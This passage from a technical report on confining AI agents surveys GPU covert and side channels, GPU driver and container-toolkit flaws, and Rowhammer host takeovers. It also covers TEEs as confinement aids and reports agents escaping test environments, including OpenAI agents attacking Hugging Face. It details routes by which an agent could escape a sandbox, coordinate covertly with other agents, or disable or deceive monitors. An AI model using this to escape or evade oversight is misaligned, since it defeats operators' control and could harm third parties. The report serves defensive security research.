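| Translation cache between MIG partitions (A30) | 31 | 14 MB | About 14 months |
| PCIe bus between MIG partitions | 6 | 2.7 MB | About 6 years |
| Memory barriers between MIG partitions (H100) | 1.57 | 0.7 MB | About 23 years |

Lampson suggested in 1973 that a customer might accept a covert channel if its rate was low enough. These rates are probably low enough for model weights, but not for passwords and keys, since even the slowest channel could send a 256-bit key in under a fifth of a second. Leftover memory can leak data much faster. The AMD card in the LeftoverLocals demonstration exposed as much data during one query as the NVLink channel could carry in nearly six hours.

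### What a confined agent could do with this

All of these are leaks, not escapes. Attacks that corrupt a GPU's memory, such as Rowhammer, are a different matter.

Most of the leaks also require the agent to run its own code on a GPU it shares with the victim. Many agents can't do this. A coding agent's model usually runs on the model developer's servers, and the sandbox where the agent runs commands needs only a CPU. The risk comes mainly from agents that train or test models or do scientific computing, because their operators have to give them a GPU.

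An agent that shares a GPU with another user could spy on that user through side channels, but it would learn fairly little. The high scores reported for these attacks come from tests in which the observer chose from a fixed list of models or websites it had studied in advance. A private model would not be on such a list. Knowing which model the victim is running could still help an attacker choose inputs that exploit that model's known weaknesses. On a public cloud, the attacker must also share hardware with the victim, which it may not be able to arrange.

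Covert channels are more worrying for an operator who runs many agents on the same GPUs, because the agents don't have to find each other. OpenAI could read the notes its agents had left in the package service, but messages sent through GPU timing would not appear in any network log. Even over the slow H100 channel, a 1,000-character note would take about five seconds to send. An agent without internet access could also pass data to an internet-connected program on the same GPU.

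Both agents would have to know the method and agree on a code, which is hard if they cannot otherwise communicate. Copies of the same model might arrive at the same scheme independently, but none of these papers tested that. In these papers, people designed the channels and wrote the programs at both ends.

### Defences

The simplest defence is to withhold the GPU from agents that don't need it. For the rest, the operator can choose a sharing mode based on how much the users trust each other. Time-slicing and MPS are reasonable for sharing a GPU among one user's programs. MIG removes several of the known channels between users who don't trust each other and narrows others, and the H100 protects the translation cache better than the A100. On AMD hardware, the operator also has to switch on the mode that clears leftover data.

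Grouping tenants by owner works against side channels, because owners don't need to spy on their own programs. It does not help against covert channels between agents with the same owner. An operator that wants to prevent its agents from cooperating has to treat each one as a separate tenant.

Restricting what users can measure gives limited protection. NVIDIA lets operators block ordinary users from reading performance counters, but *NVBleed* identified Blender characters with a score of over 83% from timing alone. Making clocks less precise would also hinder legitimate programs, and an attacker may be able to build a substitute clock.

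Another defense is to hide the signal in noise. Zhang and colleagues built a monitor for the A30 that watches the shared translation cache from a spare MIG partition and floods the cache with activity when it detects an attack. It disrupted the covert channel without slowing other tenants' work, but it uses a partition that the provider could otherwise rent out. Victims can also add noise themselves, but for the barrier channel on the H100, this would slow their own memory operations much more than anyone else's. Monitors that look for unusual cache activity would probably miss the time-slice attack because it uses so little of the GPU.

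Giving each tenant its own GPU removes every channel that depends on sharing the chip, but it leaves expensive hardware idle. The operator must still clear the GPU's memory before the next tenant arrives and make sure no NVLink connection joins the GPU to another tenant's. The GPU may also share the PCIe bus with other devices in the server, and removing that channel requires giving each tenant a whole server.

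## Can code running on a GPU take over its host?

Giving each tenant a separate GPU stops most spying between tenants, but it does not protect the host. In 2026 several research teams showed that an ordinary program running on a GPU can gain full control of the host. When an operator gives a sandbox a GPU, the code inside can also reach a large piece of software in the host's kernel and a device that can read and write the host's memory.

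### The driver and the device

Programs use a GPU by calling libraries such as CUDA, NVIDIA's software for general computing on GPUs. The libraries pass requests to a driver in the host's kernel. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPUBreach* that this driver allocates GPU memory, submits work to the GPU, moves data, and maintains the address tables that keep programs' memory separate. It runs with the kernel's full privileges, so a flaw in any of these functions could give an attacker control of the host.

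A container with a GPU normally uses the host's driver. System-call filters do little to protect that driver because most requests to it go through one general-purpose system call, and a filter can't see enough of each request to tell whether it's dangerous. NVIDIA also distributes its driver separately from Linux, so the operator has a second set of kernel updates to install.

A GPU can copy data to and from main memory without involving the main processor. The processor's memory protections apply to programs running on the processor, so they don't restrict the GPU. An attacker who fully controls the GPU may therefore be able to rewrite the host kernel's memory.

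### What the IOMMU prevents and what it leaves open

The IOMMU is hardware that blocks a device's requests for any part of main memory that the host has not assigned to it. It restricts a compromised GPU, which could otherwise reach all of main memory, to little more than the buffers that the driver uses to communicate with the GPU.

Many machines run with the IOMMU off. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) quotes a news report that the IOMMU is off by default in BIOS settings, which control a computer's hardware at startup. The operating system may also leave it off, as Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) note of Ubuntu in *GPUThor*.

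The IOMMU restricts where the GPU can write but does not check whether the contents are safe. Even when it is on, the driver's buffers remain open to the GPU because the GPU and driver need them to work together. GPUBreach found dozens of places where NVIDIA's driver used values from these buffers without checking them. Normally only trusted components of the GPU write those values, but a compromised GPU can write false ones, which can make the driver overwrite kernel memory that the GPU itself can't reach.

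This weakness is in the driver, so it does not depend on the GPU model. Lin and colleagues confirmed it in driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. They recommend that the driver treat everything it receives from the GPU as untrusted and check it before use.

### Flaws in the software that connects containers to GPUs

A container has its own files, which usually don't include the libraries and device files that GPU programs need. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit adds them from the host when the container starts. Like runc, the toolkit has root privileges on the host and handles images that may come from untrusted sources.

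In September 2024 NVIDIA released version 1.16.2 of its container toolkit to fix CVE-2024-0132, a flaw with a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. A race condition between checking a file and using it let a hostile image gain access to the host's file system. The fix was incomplete. NVIDIA recorded the remaining problem as CVE-2025-23359 and fixed it in version 1.17.4 in February 2025. For about five months, operators who had installed the first update could reasonably have believed they were safe.

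Another flaw, CVE-2025-23266, became public in July 2025 and also scored 9.0. *NVIDIAScape*, by the cloud security company Wiz, traces it to how the toolkit handled hooks, small programs that run while a container starts. A malicious container could gain root access to the host, and Wiz described the escape as only three lines long. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29902* (2025) reports that the flaw affected toolkit versions up to 1.17.7 and versions up to 25.3.0 of GPU Operator, NVIDIA's software for managing GPUs in Kubernetes. Toolkit 1.17.8 and GPU Operator 25.3.1 fixed it.

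Cloud services that ran customers' own containers on shared GPU machines were most at risk. Wiz says many such services use the toolkit. Like the 2025 runc flaws, these flaws take effect when a container starts, so among agents they mattered mainly for those that could build and start images.

Virtual GPUs depend on different software, which has also had flaws. In January 2025 NVIDIA fixed CVE-2024-0146, which let a malicious guest corrupt memory in the virtual GPU manager and possibly run code on the host.

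### Rowhammer

An operator can fix all of these flaws by installing updates. Rowhammer is harder to fix because it is a weakness in the memory chips. The chips store each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells sit in tightly packed rows. When a program reads one row repeatedly and very quickly, charge can leak from the cells in neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip, so the program can change data it has no permission to write. Researchers have known of the effect in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. Manufacturers have added defences to the chips, but attackers have repeatedly found ways around them.

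In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to flip bits in the memory of a separate graphics card. They used NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory that is also available in the cloud. They found only about 16 flips per gigabyte, but those were enough to corrupt a machine-learning model's weights and make it less accurate. The attack corrupted another program's data but did not give the attacker control of anything.

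GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, three papers at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026, corrupted the GPU's address tables instead of damaging data at random. These tables are stored in the same memory as users' data, and a flipped bit in the right place can give a program control of its own table. The program can then read and change anything in the GPU's memory, including other users' data.

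On an RTX A6000, GPUBreach used this control to steal secret keys from an NVIDIA cryptography library and to copy a language model's weights. It also changed one instruction in a widely used mathematics library, which cut the accuracy of some image models from as much as 80% to zero. The keys leaked while the attacker and victim were taking turns on the GPU, so time-slicing did not protect the victim.

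GDDRHammer and GeForge used the GPU to read and write the host's main memory directly, so they worked only with the IOMMU off. GPUBreach worked even with the IOMMU on because it exploited the driver's trust in the GPU. All three attacks required only permission to run ordinary programs on the GPU, and none needed another tenant on the machine.

Accounts differ on whether GDDRHammer can take over the host. heise online's *GPUBreach* says that GDDRHammer does not give the attacker a root shell. *GPU Memory Exploits*, a web page by the GDDRHammer and GeForge teams, says that both attacks can read and write all of the main processor's memory, which is enough to take over the machine. The accounts may differ only because the GeForge team recorded a demonstration of this last step and the GDDRHammer team did not.

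The table compares these attacks with GPUThor, published in August 2026 by the same University of Toronto group as GPUHammer and GPUBreach. The flip rates, collected by Lin and colleagues, are for the RTX A6000 with error correction off.

| Attack | Cards attacked | Flips per gigabyte | Most serious result | Did the IOMMU have to be off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | RTX A6000 | 16 | Less accurate models | Not relevant, as it did not target the host |
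| GDDRHammer (2026) | RTX A6000 | 758 | Access to all main memory | Yes |
| GeForge (2026) | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | 18 | Root on the host | Yes |
| GPUBreach (2026) | RTX A6000 | 45 | Root on the host | No |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 114,488 | Root on the host despite error correction (A6000 only) | No for one method, yes for the other |

### What error correction changes

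Workstation GPUs can protect their memory with error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits used to detect and repair errors. NVIDIA recommended ECC in July 2025 in response to GPUHammer, and it stopped all the GPU attacks known before GPUThor. On these cards, ECC is thought to store one byte of check data for each 16-byte block. It can correct one flipped bit per block and detect two, but three flips can cause it to miscorrect the data without reporting an error.

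ECC therefore works as long as flips are rare enough that two or three almost never land in the same block. If *n* flips fall at random among *W* blocks, the expected numbers of blocks with two and three flips are roughly:

two flips: n² / 2W        three flips: n³ / 6W²

Lin and colleagues tested four sections of each card's memory. At GDDRHammer's rate, four sections of an A6000 would have about 380 flips among 34 million blocks, with 0.002 expected double flips. GPUThor uses a more intense pattern of memory accesses, which caused about 94,000 flips among 17 million blocks on the A5000, the most vulnerable card. For that many flips, the formulas predict about 265 double flips and 0.5 triple flips. The researchers found 306 double flips and two triple flips. Doubling the number of flips roughly quadruples the number of double flips, which is why ECC could stop every earlier attack but fail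 against a stronger one.

Those counts come from tests with ECC off. The researchers then switched ECC on in their own A6000 and found two ways to take over the host. In the first, ECC did not detect a triple flip, so the attacker could continue as in GPUBreach and gain root on the host, even with the IOMMU on. The second used double flips, which the GPU detects. However, the GPU takes about ten milliseconds after detection to stop the program, and the attacker needs less than one to gain root on the host. This method worked only with the IOMMU off.

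The first method is more worrying because it got past both main defences, but it depends on a usable triple flip, which is rare. In all their tests with ECC on, Lin and colleagues found only one, compared with 26 usable double flips out of 94. Finding the weak spots without setting off an alarm took about four days, and the attack then took less than two minutes.

GPUThor can also disable a GPU, so an agent could do considerable damage even if its attack failed. On the A6000 with ECC on, GPUThor caused an average of one uncorrectable error an hour. Each error stops every program on the card until someone resets it, which can take up to 20 minutes in a cloud. After enough errors in one section of memory, the GPU reports itself as defective.

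### Which GPUs are vulnerable?

All the published takeovers used GDDR6 cards from NVIDIA's 2020 Ampere generation. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says that GPUThor defeated error correction (ECC) on all four of its test cards, but the researchers showed this only on the A6000, because the cloud provider that rented them the other three did not let them switch ECC on.

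GDDR6 memory does not by itself make a card vulnerable to GPUThor. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on several other GDDR6 cards, including the A10, L4 and L40. They also found none on the RTX 4090, which has GDDR6X memory, or the A30, which has HBM2.

Nobody has demonstrated such an attack on the A100 or H100, the data-centre GPUs widely used for AI. According to the GDDRHammer and GeForge teams, the memory chips in these GPUs have built-in ECC, which probably hides single bit flips. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* explains that this protection is always on in Hopper and Blackwell GPUs that support it. The A100 and later server GPUs can also confine a memory error to the program that caused it, so a crash is less likely to affect other tenants. Lin and colleagues warn that this would not stop an attack based on silent triple flips,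 if someone could cause them on such a card.

A card may still be vulnerable even if researchers have not yet flipped its bits. In 2025 researchers found 16 flips per gigabyte on the A6000, and a year later the same group found more than 7,000 times as many on the same model, though its memory had not become weaker. A failed test shows only that one pattern of accesses did not work, and the chips' defences differ enough that each model may need a different pattern. NVIDIA's notice suggests that GPUs from its Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell generations may be affected.

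Human researchers developed all of these attacks, and none of the papers tested whether an AI agent could carry one out. But the code for GPUBreach is public, and the GPUThor team planned to release its code on 15 November 2026. An agent may therefore only need to adapt an existing attack to its GPU, which is much easier than inventing one.

### How NVIDIA and cloud providers responded

The Toronto group reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA in November 2025 and later to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. NVIDIA replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice. Google paid the researchers $600. heise online compares this with the as much as $43,000 Google has paid for serious flaws in Chrome, and concludes that the company did not consider GPUBreach very dangerous.

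NVIDIA published new advice when GPUThor appeared, and OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computers for scientific research, summarised it for its members. NVIDIA recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, monitoring memory errors and unexpected resets, reviewing how users share GPUs, and choosing data-centre products where security matters most. It says a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the attack on the host, though "limit" is more accurate given the triple-flip result.

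A driver update alone can't fully solve the problem, as OSG notes. A more complete fix would need stronger error correction or better defences inside the memory chips, which owners can't add to a card they already have. NVIDIA could still make the last step of GPUBreach much harder by having the driver check what the GPU sends it.

ECC uses 6.25% of these cards' memory and can slow them by up to 10%, so some providers leave it off. GPUBreach reports that two cloud companies rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. Customers of such companies may be unable to follow NVIDIA's advice.

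Monitoring is useful because most attempts cause many corrected errors before they succeed. But the error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and a silent triple flip does not trigger the GPU's repair mechanism. Limiting how long an agent can use a card would also hinder an attack that takes days to prepare. But the weak spots are in the physical card, so an agent that kept its notes could resume the search if it later received the same card.

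### Ways of giving a sandbox a GPU

Containers usually access the GPU through the host's driver. This is fast and convenient, and it lets several containers share a GPU. But it also exposes the whole driver to the agent, and an agent that successfully attacks the driver gains control of the host's kernel.

gVisor, the substitute kernel described earlier, puts a filter in front of the driver. It passes on only the kinds of request that it recognises, which removes the rarely used parts of the driver from the attack surface. The filter has to match the driver closely, so gVisor supports only certain driver versions. The permitted requests still reach the host's driver, and a flaw in the code behind them could still give an agent the host.

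The filter would probably do little against Rowhammer. A GPU program causes the bit flips by reading its own memory, and gVisor does not intercept those reads. In an attack like GPUBreach, the compromised GPU then writes directly to the driver's buffers, also bypassing the filter.

An operator can instead pass a whole GPU to a VM. This moves the GPU driver, the most exposed software, from the host's kernel to the guest's, and the IOMMU limits the GPU to the guest's memory. If an agent exploits the driver, or uses a GPUBreach-style attack to make the GPU send the driver false data, it gains control of the guest's kernel but still has to escape from the VM to reach the host.

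This arrangement has its own weaknesses. The hypervisor must configure the IOMMU correctly and reset the card between users, and firmware on the card might stay compromised after a reset. Only one VM can use the card at a time. The operator may also need a hypervisor with more features than a minimal one like Firecracker, which launched without any way to attach a physical device. GPUThor reports causing bit flips from inside rented cloud VMs, so a VM does not prevent Rowhammer itself, but the published host takeovers did not cross a VM boundary.

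Virtual GPUs and MIG partitions are a compromise for operators who want both VMs and GPU sharing. A virtual GPU keeps the guest's driver inside the VM but adds NVIDIA's manager program on the host. GPUBreach does not work when several virtual GPUs time-share one card, because NVIDIA disables a memory feature that the attack needs. The GPUBreach paper lists MIG's effect on the attack as unknown.

| Method | Host software the agent can reach | What the agent gains by exploiting the GPU driver |
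|---|---|---|
| Container with the host's driver | The whole driver | The host's kernel |
| gVisor | The parts of the driver behind permitted requests | The host's kernel |
| Virtual GPU in a VM | Hypervisor and virtual GPU manager | The guest's kernel |
| Whole GPU passed to a VM | Hypervisor and its device-assignment code | The guest's kernel |

For an agent that may try to escape, the evidence favours a VM with a whole GPU passed through to it, the IOMMU and ECC enabled, and a card on which nobody has demonstrated bit flips. A container that uses the host's GPU driver is hard to justify for such an agent, even on a machine with no other tenants.

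### Does the agent need a GPU?

Most agents' sandboxes, as noted earlier, need no GPU, although The Next Web warns that an agent in a sandbox runs "on the card". An agent without a GPU in its sandbox can influence its model's GPUs only through the text it sends, and the developer's software controls how those GPUs use their memory. Rowhammer needs precise control over memory accesses, which text alone is unlikely to provide. The risk is greater when someone runs both the model and the agent's commands on one workstation, because a container with access to the GPU then exposes the host's driver.

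When an agent does need a GPU, the operator can still keep it out of the main sandbox by having the agent submit jobs to a separate machine that returns only the results. If the agent writes the code for those jobs, that machine needs the same protection as any other sandbox, but taking it over would not expose the files and credentials in the agent's main workspace. If the agent needs only a fixed operation, such as running a particular model on its data, the operator can offer that operation as a service without letting the agent run its own code on a GPU.

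## Does confidential computing help to confine an agent?

An ordinary virtual machine (VM) protects the host from the guest, but the hypervisor can still read and change everything in the guest's memory. A cloud customer therefore has to trust the provider, its staff and anyone who might break into its servers. Confidential computing aims to remove the need for most of that trust. It runs the workload in a trusted execution environment (TEE), where the hardware is meant to stop the host from reading or altering the workload's memory.

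### Encrypted memory, a measured start and attestation

AMD's version, SEV-SNP, protects a whole VM on EPYC server processors. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how it works. When a protected VM starts, a small security processor on the same chip generates an encryption key for it and loads the key into the memory controller. The controller encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. The hypervisor never receives the key, so it gets only ciphertext (encrypted data) when it reads the VM's memory. The processor also encrypts the contents of the VM's registers each time control passes to the hypervisor.

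Encryption alone does not prevent tampering. The hypervisor still controls which physical memory the VM uses, so it could replace data with an old copy without being able to read it. SEV-SNP therefore keeps a table of which VM owns each piece of memory. The processor checks memory accesses against the table and raises an error if one does not match.

In the next step, called a measured start, the security processor computes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, of the VM's initial contents. Any change to the starting software changes the fingerprint.

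The VM can then request an attestation report, a signed statement that contains the fingerprint and the processor's firmware version. The signing key comes from secrets that AMD sets in each chip during manufacturing. A remote party checks the signature against AMD's certificates and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. If both checks pass, it can send the VM a password, a decryption key or a private file.

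Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) apply the same general scheme to VMs on Xeon processors. SGX, an older Intel technology, protects selected parts of a program instead of a whole VM.

NVIDIA extends the protection to its GPUs. The VM and the GPU exchange encrypted data through a buffer in main memory, and the GPU produces its own attestation report. In the full confidential mode, the driver accepts no work until the user or NVIDIA's attestation software marks the GPU as ready. The GPU part is harder for outsiders to assess because NVIDIA's system is proprietary and highly complex. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) had to reconstruct how it works in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*.

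A fingerprint identifies software but does not show that the software is safe. Asad and colleagues point out that a VM with a hidden back door would still produce a valid report. Attestation is even less informative about an agent, because most of the code an agent runs does not exist when the VM starts. A report can show which sandbox the agent started in, but it does not cover what the agent did there afterwards.

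### Protection in the opposite direction

A TEE protects the workload from the host, which is the reverse of what confinement requires. Under SEV-SNP's threat model, the hypervisor, the host's operating system and the provider's monitoring software are possible attackers, and the code inside the VM is trusted. An operator who wants to confine an agent instead trusts the host and treats the code inside the VM as a possible attacker. NVIDIA warns in its documentation that confidential computing does not protect against threats within the VM.

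Encrypting an agent's memory also does not close any of the escape routes described earlier. An agent in a protected VM can exploit a bug in the hypervisor's device code just as an agent in an ordinary VM can.

Confidential computing could even make an escape easier. NVIDIA's reference design for confidential containers runs them in Kata VMs under QEMU, which has far more device code than Firecracker. An operator who moved an agent from a Firecracker microVM to this design would probably give the agent more code to attack.

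The host still has some control. SEV-SNP does not guarantee that a VM will keep running, so the hypervisor can pause it or shut it down at any time. The operator can also limit the VM's processor time and filter its network traffic.

### Putting the agent inside a TEE

This placement's clearest benefit is protecting the agent's data from everyone else on the machine. Suppose two agents run in separate VMs on one host, and the first escapes and takes over the hypervisor. According to Asad and colleagues, an attacker with the hypervisor's privileges still cannot reach the memory of a protected VM. The TEE would therefore limit what the first agent gained by escaping, though it would not have prevented the escape.

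Attestation can also give outsiders evidence about the sandbox. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) applies this idea to guardrails, which are programs that check what an agent receives or produces. The guardrail runs in a TEE, and the attestation report lets a user verify that the agent's developer used it.

However, the attestation report covers only what the hardware measured. A network filter on the host is outside the VM, so its rules are not part of the VM's fingerprint. If a configuration mistake outside the VM leaves the internet reachable, as in the Claude evaluations mentioned earlier, the report looks the same as it would without the mistake.

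The main drawback is that the operator can observe less. The operator of an ordinary VM can examine its memory from the host, where the agent cannot easily interfere. With SEV-SNP, the same inspection returns ciphertext. Administrators also often investigate a misbehaving program by running commands inside its container, but NVIDIA's design includes a policy that stops the host from running unauthorised ones. The host can still record when the VM runs, how much traffic it sends and where.

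An operator could move the monitoring software into the VM, but an agent that took over the guest's kernel might then disable it. SEV-SNP can partly solve this by dividing the VM into privilege levels, so that a monitor at a higher level than the guest's kernel could stay out of its reach. The operator would have to build this monitor into the VM before the VM started, and any flaw in the monitor could expose it to the agent.

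Researchers who propose TEEs for agents do not consider them sufficient on their own. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) also requires verifying the components that influence an agent and supervising its actions. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that external tools and services remain outside the trusted boundary. A TEE would not have helped in the Claude Cowork case, for example, because the agent used only access it had been granted.

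This placement therefore suits a customer who trusts the agent more than the cloud provider. If an operator owns the servers and worries mainly about the agent, this placement hides the agent's activity from the operator and does little to contain the agent.

### Putting weights, keys or monitors inside a TEE

It is better to do the opposite, running the agent in an ordinary sandbox, where the operator can watch it, and using a TEE to protect whatever the agent must not obtain. If the agent escapes and gains control of the host, it becomes the kind of attacker that SEV-SNP and TDX were designed to resist. The KVM flaw that exposed a DigitalOcean host's memory would let an attacker read passwords in an ordinary VM's memory, but data from a protected VM should appear only as ciphertext.

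NVIDIA describes a way to protect model weights with confidential computing. The owner encrypts the weights and keeps the key in a separate service, which releases it only if attestation evidence from both the processor and the GPU is satisfactory. The VM then decrypts the weights inside the TEE. NVIDIA intends this for developers who install models in a customer's data centre and do not want the customer's administrators to copy them. An escaped agent with root privileges would have much the same powers as those administrators, so the design should hinder it too.

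A TEE is better at preventing secrets from being copied than from being misused. If a protected service signs any document it receives, an agent can get its own documents signed without seeing the key. An agent that cannot copy a model's weights may still be able to send the model prompts. The service also needs rules for which requests to accept, and encrypting its memory does not provide them.

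An agent that controls the host cannot read or rewrite a monitor in a TEE, but it can pause the monitor or cut its network connection. It may also be able to falsify information that reaches the monitor through the host. NVIDIA similarly warns that settings and storage supplied from outside a protected VM can still be manipulated.

An operator can reduce the first danger by making the agent's access depend on the monitor. For example, the monitor could hold the only credential that an outside service accepts, so pausing the monitor would also cut the agent off from that service. Protecting the monitor's information is harder, because that information would have to come from somewhere the agent cannot control, such as a network device outside the host.

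The operator also loses some visibility into the protected software, but this matters less than it would with an agent, because the operator chose that software and can build suitable logs into it.

### Can several protected VMs share a GPU?

NVIDIA designed the second generation of MIG so that each partition of a GPU could belong to a separate TEE. When Gu and colleagues wrote *Behind Bars*, NVIDIA had not released the driver needed to combine MIG with confidential computing. Its later documentation still does not list the combination as supported.

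The driver notes from NVIDIA (2025) cover only modes that give a VM one or more whole GPUs, and they exclude MPS. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential containers list the H100, H200, B200 and RTX Pro 6000 for the first general release, also as whole GPUs. Version 1.1.0 adds the B300 on the same terms.

Posts on NVIDIA's developer forum are consistent with this, though they are weaker evidence. In *MIG + Confidential Computing*, a user who could not switch on both features received an undated reply that the combination is "not currently supported". In *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, another user noticed that a newer NVIDIA white paper no longer mentioned several tenants sharing one GPU. Nobody in that discussion reported a working set-up.

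An operator should therefore expect to give each protected VM at least one GPU of its own. NVIDIA's confidential containers also require every GPU on the host to be in confidential mode, so an operator can't protect a model on one GPU and use the others in the same server for ordinary work.

### The physical attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that broke TEEs with cheap hardware. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module.

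| Attack | Access needed | Cost of equipment | Memory type | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Server's motherboard | Under €50 | DDR4 | Access to memory protected by Intel SGX or AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | Server's memory slots | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Theft of an SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Server's memory slots and a modified kernel | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Theft of an attestation key for SGX and TDX, and of signing keys from a SEV-SNP VM |

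KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, says the attack leaves no trace and suggests that data-centre maintenance staff or a government could carry it out. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that WireTap used second-hand electronics.

The WireTap researchers also developed *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), an attack that affected newer servers. The paper notes that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The researchers built theirs with tweezers, a simple soldering iron and an outdated signal analyser. The attack works because the servers' processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same ciphertext.

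The researchers stole an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel rated as fully up to date. They could use the key to sign reports for software that had no protection. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation check by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer.

The vendors regard these attacks as out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position on physical attacks, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* offers fixes for another physical attack that the company also considers out of scope.

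Asad and colleagues explain that this position assumes the cloud company will not tamper with the hardware, even though SEV-SNP treats the company as untrusted when it operates the hypervisor. The same company usually runs the hypervisor and controls the hardware, so a customer who fears the provider itself gets less protection than the name "confidential computing" suggests.

A software agent cannot install an interposer. If it escaped to the host, it could perhaps modify the kernel, as TEE.fail requires, but it would still need a person to open the server. An agent might try to deceive or pay someone to do this, though none of these researchers examined that possibility. For an operator who controls access to its own data centre, the physical attacks add little to the risk from an agent.

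### Attacks that need only software

Other attacks need no physical access but require control of the host. An agent inside its sandbox does not have that control but may gain it by escaping, which is when an operator would rely on a TEE to protect weights and keys.

A host can attack a TEE through side channels. AMD's *TDXRay* describes a research tool of the same name that lets a host trace which parts of memory a TDX-protected VM uses. AMD's *SNPeek* describes a similar toolkit for SEV-SNP.

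AMD considers these techniques known and out of scope. It advises developers to write programs whose timing does not depend on secret data. Developers often do this for encryption routines, but it would be much harder for a whole language model or monitoring system. AMD's newer Zen 5 processors can also hide ciphertext and performance measurements from the hypervisor.

A more serious flaw, Fabricked (CVE-2025-54510), in how AMD's processors route memory requests became public in April 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that a malicious host could use it to read and change a protected VM's memory and forge its attestation reports, and that the attack succeeded every time. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes the effect more narrowly, as a possible loss of integrity, and says that an attacker needs administrative privileges.

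AMD had released fixes for its main server processors by 15 December 2025, four months before the disclosure. For its fourth- and fifth-generation EPYC processors, the same firmware updates also fixed a flaw that AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* disclosed in June 2026. That flaw could let a malicious hypervisor corrupt a protected VM's data, but only with precise timing.

A customer can use attestation to avoid machines that lack such fixes. SEV-SNP derives a different signing key for each firmware version, so a machine with old firmware should be unable to sign a report for a newer version. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, defeated this safeguard on Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. They used software alone to extract the secret from which the chip derives its signing keys. An attacker with that secret could forge a report for any firmware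 version.

Their attack requires root control of the host and the ability to change its firmware. AMD replies in *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) that it mitigated the first part of the attack in 2021 and that this part does not work on modern firmware. A cautious customer could still refuse to send secrets to Milan processors.

Intel's TDX has had serious flaws too. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes five vulnerabilities found in a joint review by Google and Intel. The worst would have let an untrusted operator defeat TDX completely, according to CRN's *Intel*. Intel has fixed all five. Neowin's *On Windows Patch day, Google helped Intel improve a major security feature* adds that the engineers used general-purpose AI models, including Google's Gemini, alongside manual review and specialised tools. So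 AI models are already helping experts look for flaws in TEEs, but none of these sources describes an agent breaking one on its own.

An escaped agent with root privileges could try the side channels while the protected VM was running. Fabricked would be harder to use because it takes effect while the machine starts up. The agent would have to keep control of the host through a restart, which would stop every VM and probably attract attention. On a host with current firmware, the agent would need a new flaw. A TEE is therefore a useful second barrier around weights and keys, provided the operator updates the firmware as promptly as the host's kernel.

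### Can attestation make AI evaluations more credible?

People outside an AI company usually have to take its word for how it tested a model, but attestation could give them some evidence. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* cites work by Schnabl et al. and others on verifiable "property cards". A TEE runs a test of, say, a model's accuracy, fairness or safety and signs a statement of the result. Zero-knowledge proofs, which use only mathematics to verify a computation without revealing its inputs, could serve the same purpose but need far more computing power.

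A signed result would make it harder for a company to alter a score or test a different model from the one it names, but it would not show that the test was a good one. If a model refused to cooperate, as GPT-5.2 often did on SandboxEscapeBench, its low score would be authentic but would understate its ability.

The physical attacks matter more here than for confinement. A company that tests a model on its own servers has unlimited access to the hardware, and TEE.fail showed that someone with such access can forge reports for less than $1,000. Chuang and colleagues say that some TEE users now check whether a machine is in a trusted data centre, or accept reports only from particular processors known to be in secure locations. For an AI evaluation, this would mean running the test on hardware outside the control of the developer and anyone else with a stake in the result.

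## How did AI agents get out of real test environments?

Attestation could prove which test a company ran, but not that the model stayed inside it. In 2026, several AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in security evaluations had acted on the open internet, sometimes against organisations that had nothing to do with the test. Most of these agents already had internet access, either by mistake or by design, so they did not have to break out. OpenAI's agents, however, did break out, and then attacked Hugging Face in July.

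OpenAI described the attack in a technical report in August, and Hugging Face published its own accounts. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give an outside view in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts.

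### The isolation OpenAI intended

OpenAI gave each agent a container with a shell, a browser and a tool for installing software packages. Some workloads were supposed to have no internet access, while others could read web pages through WebCache, an intermediary that enforced central rules. The package service mentioned earlier was JFrog's Artifactory, which keeps copies of public packages and downloads new ones when needed. It therefore had internet access, which many of the agents were not supposed to have.

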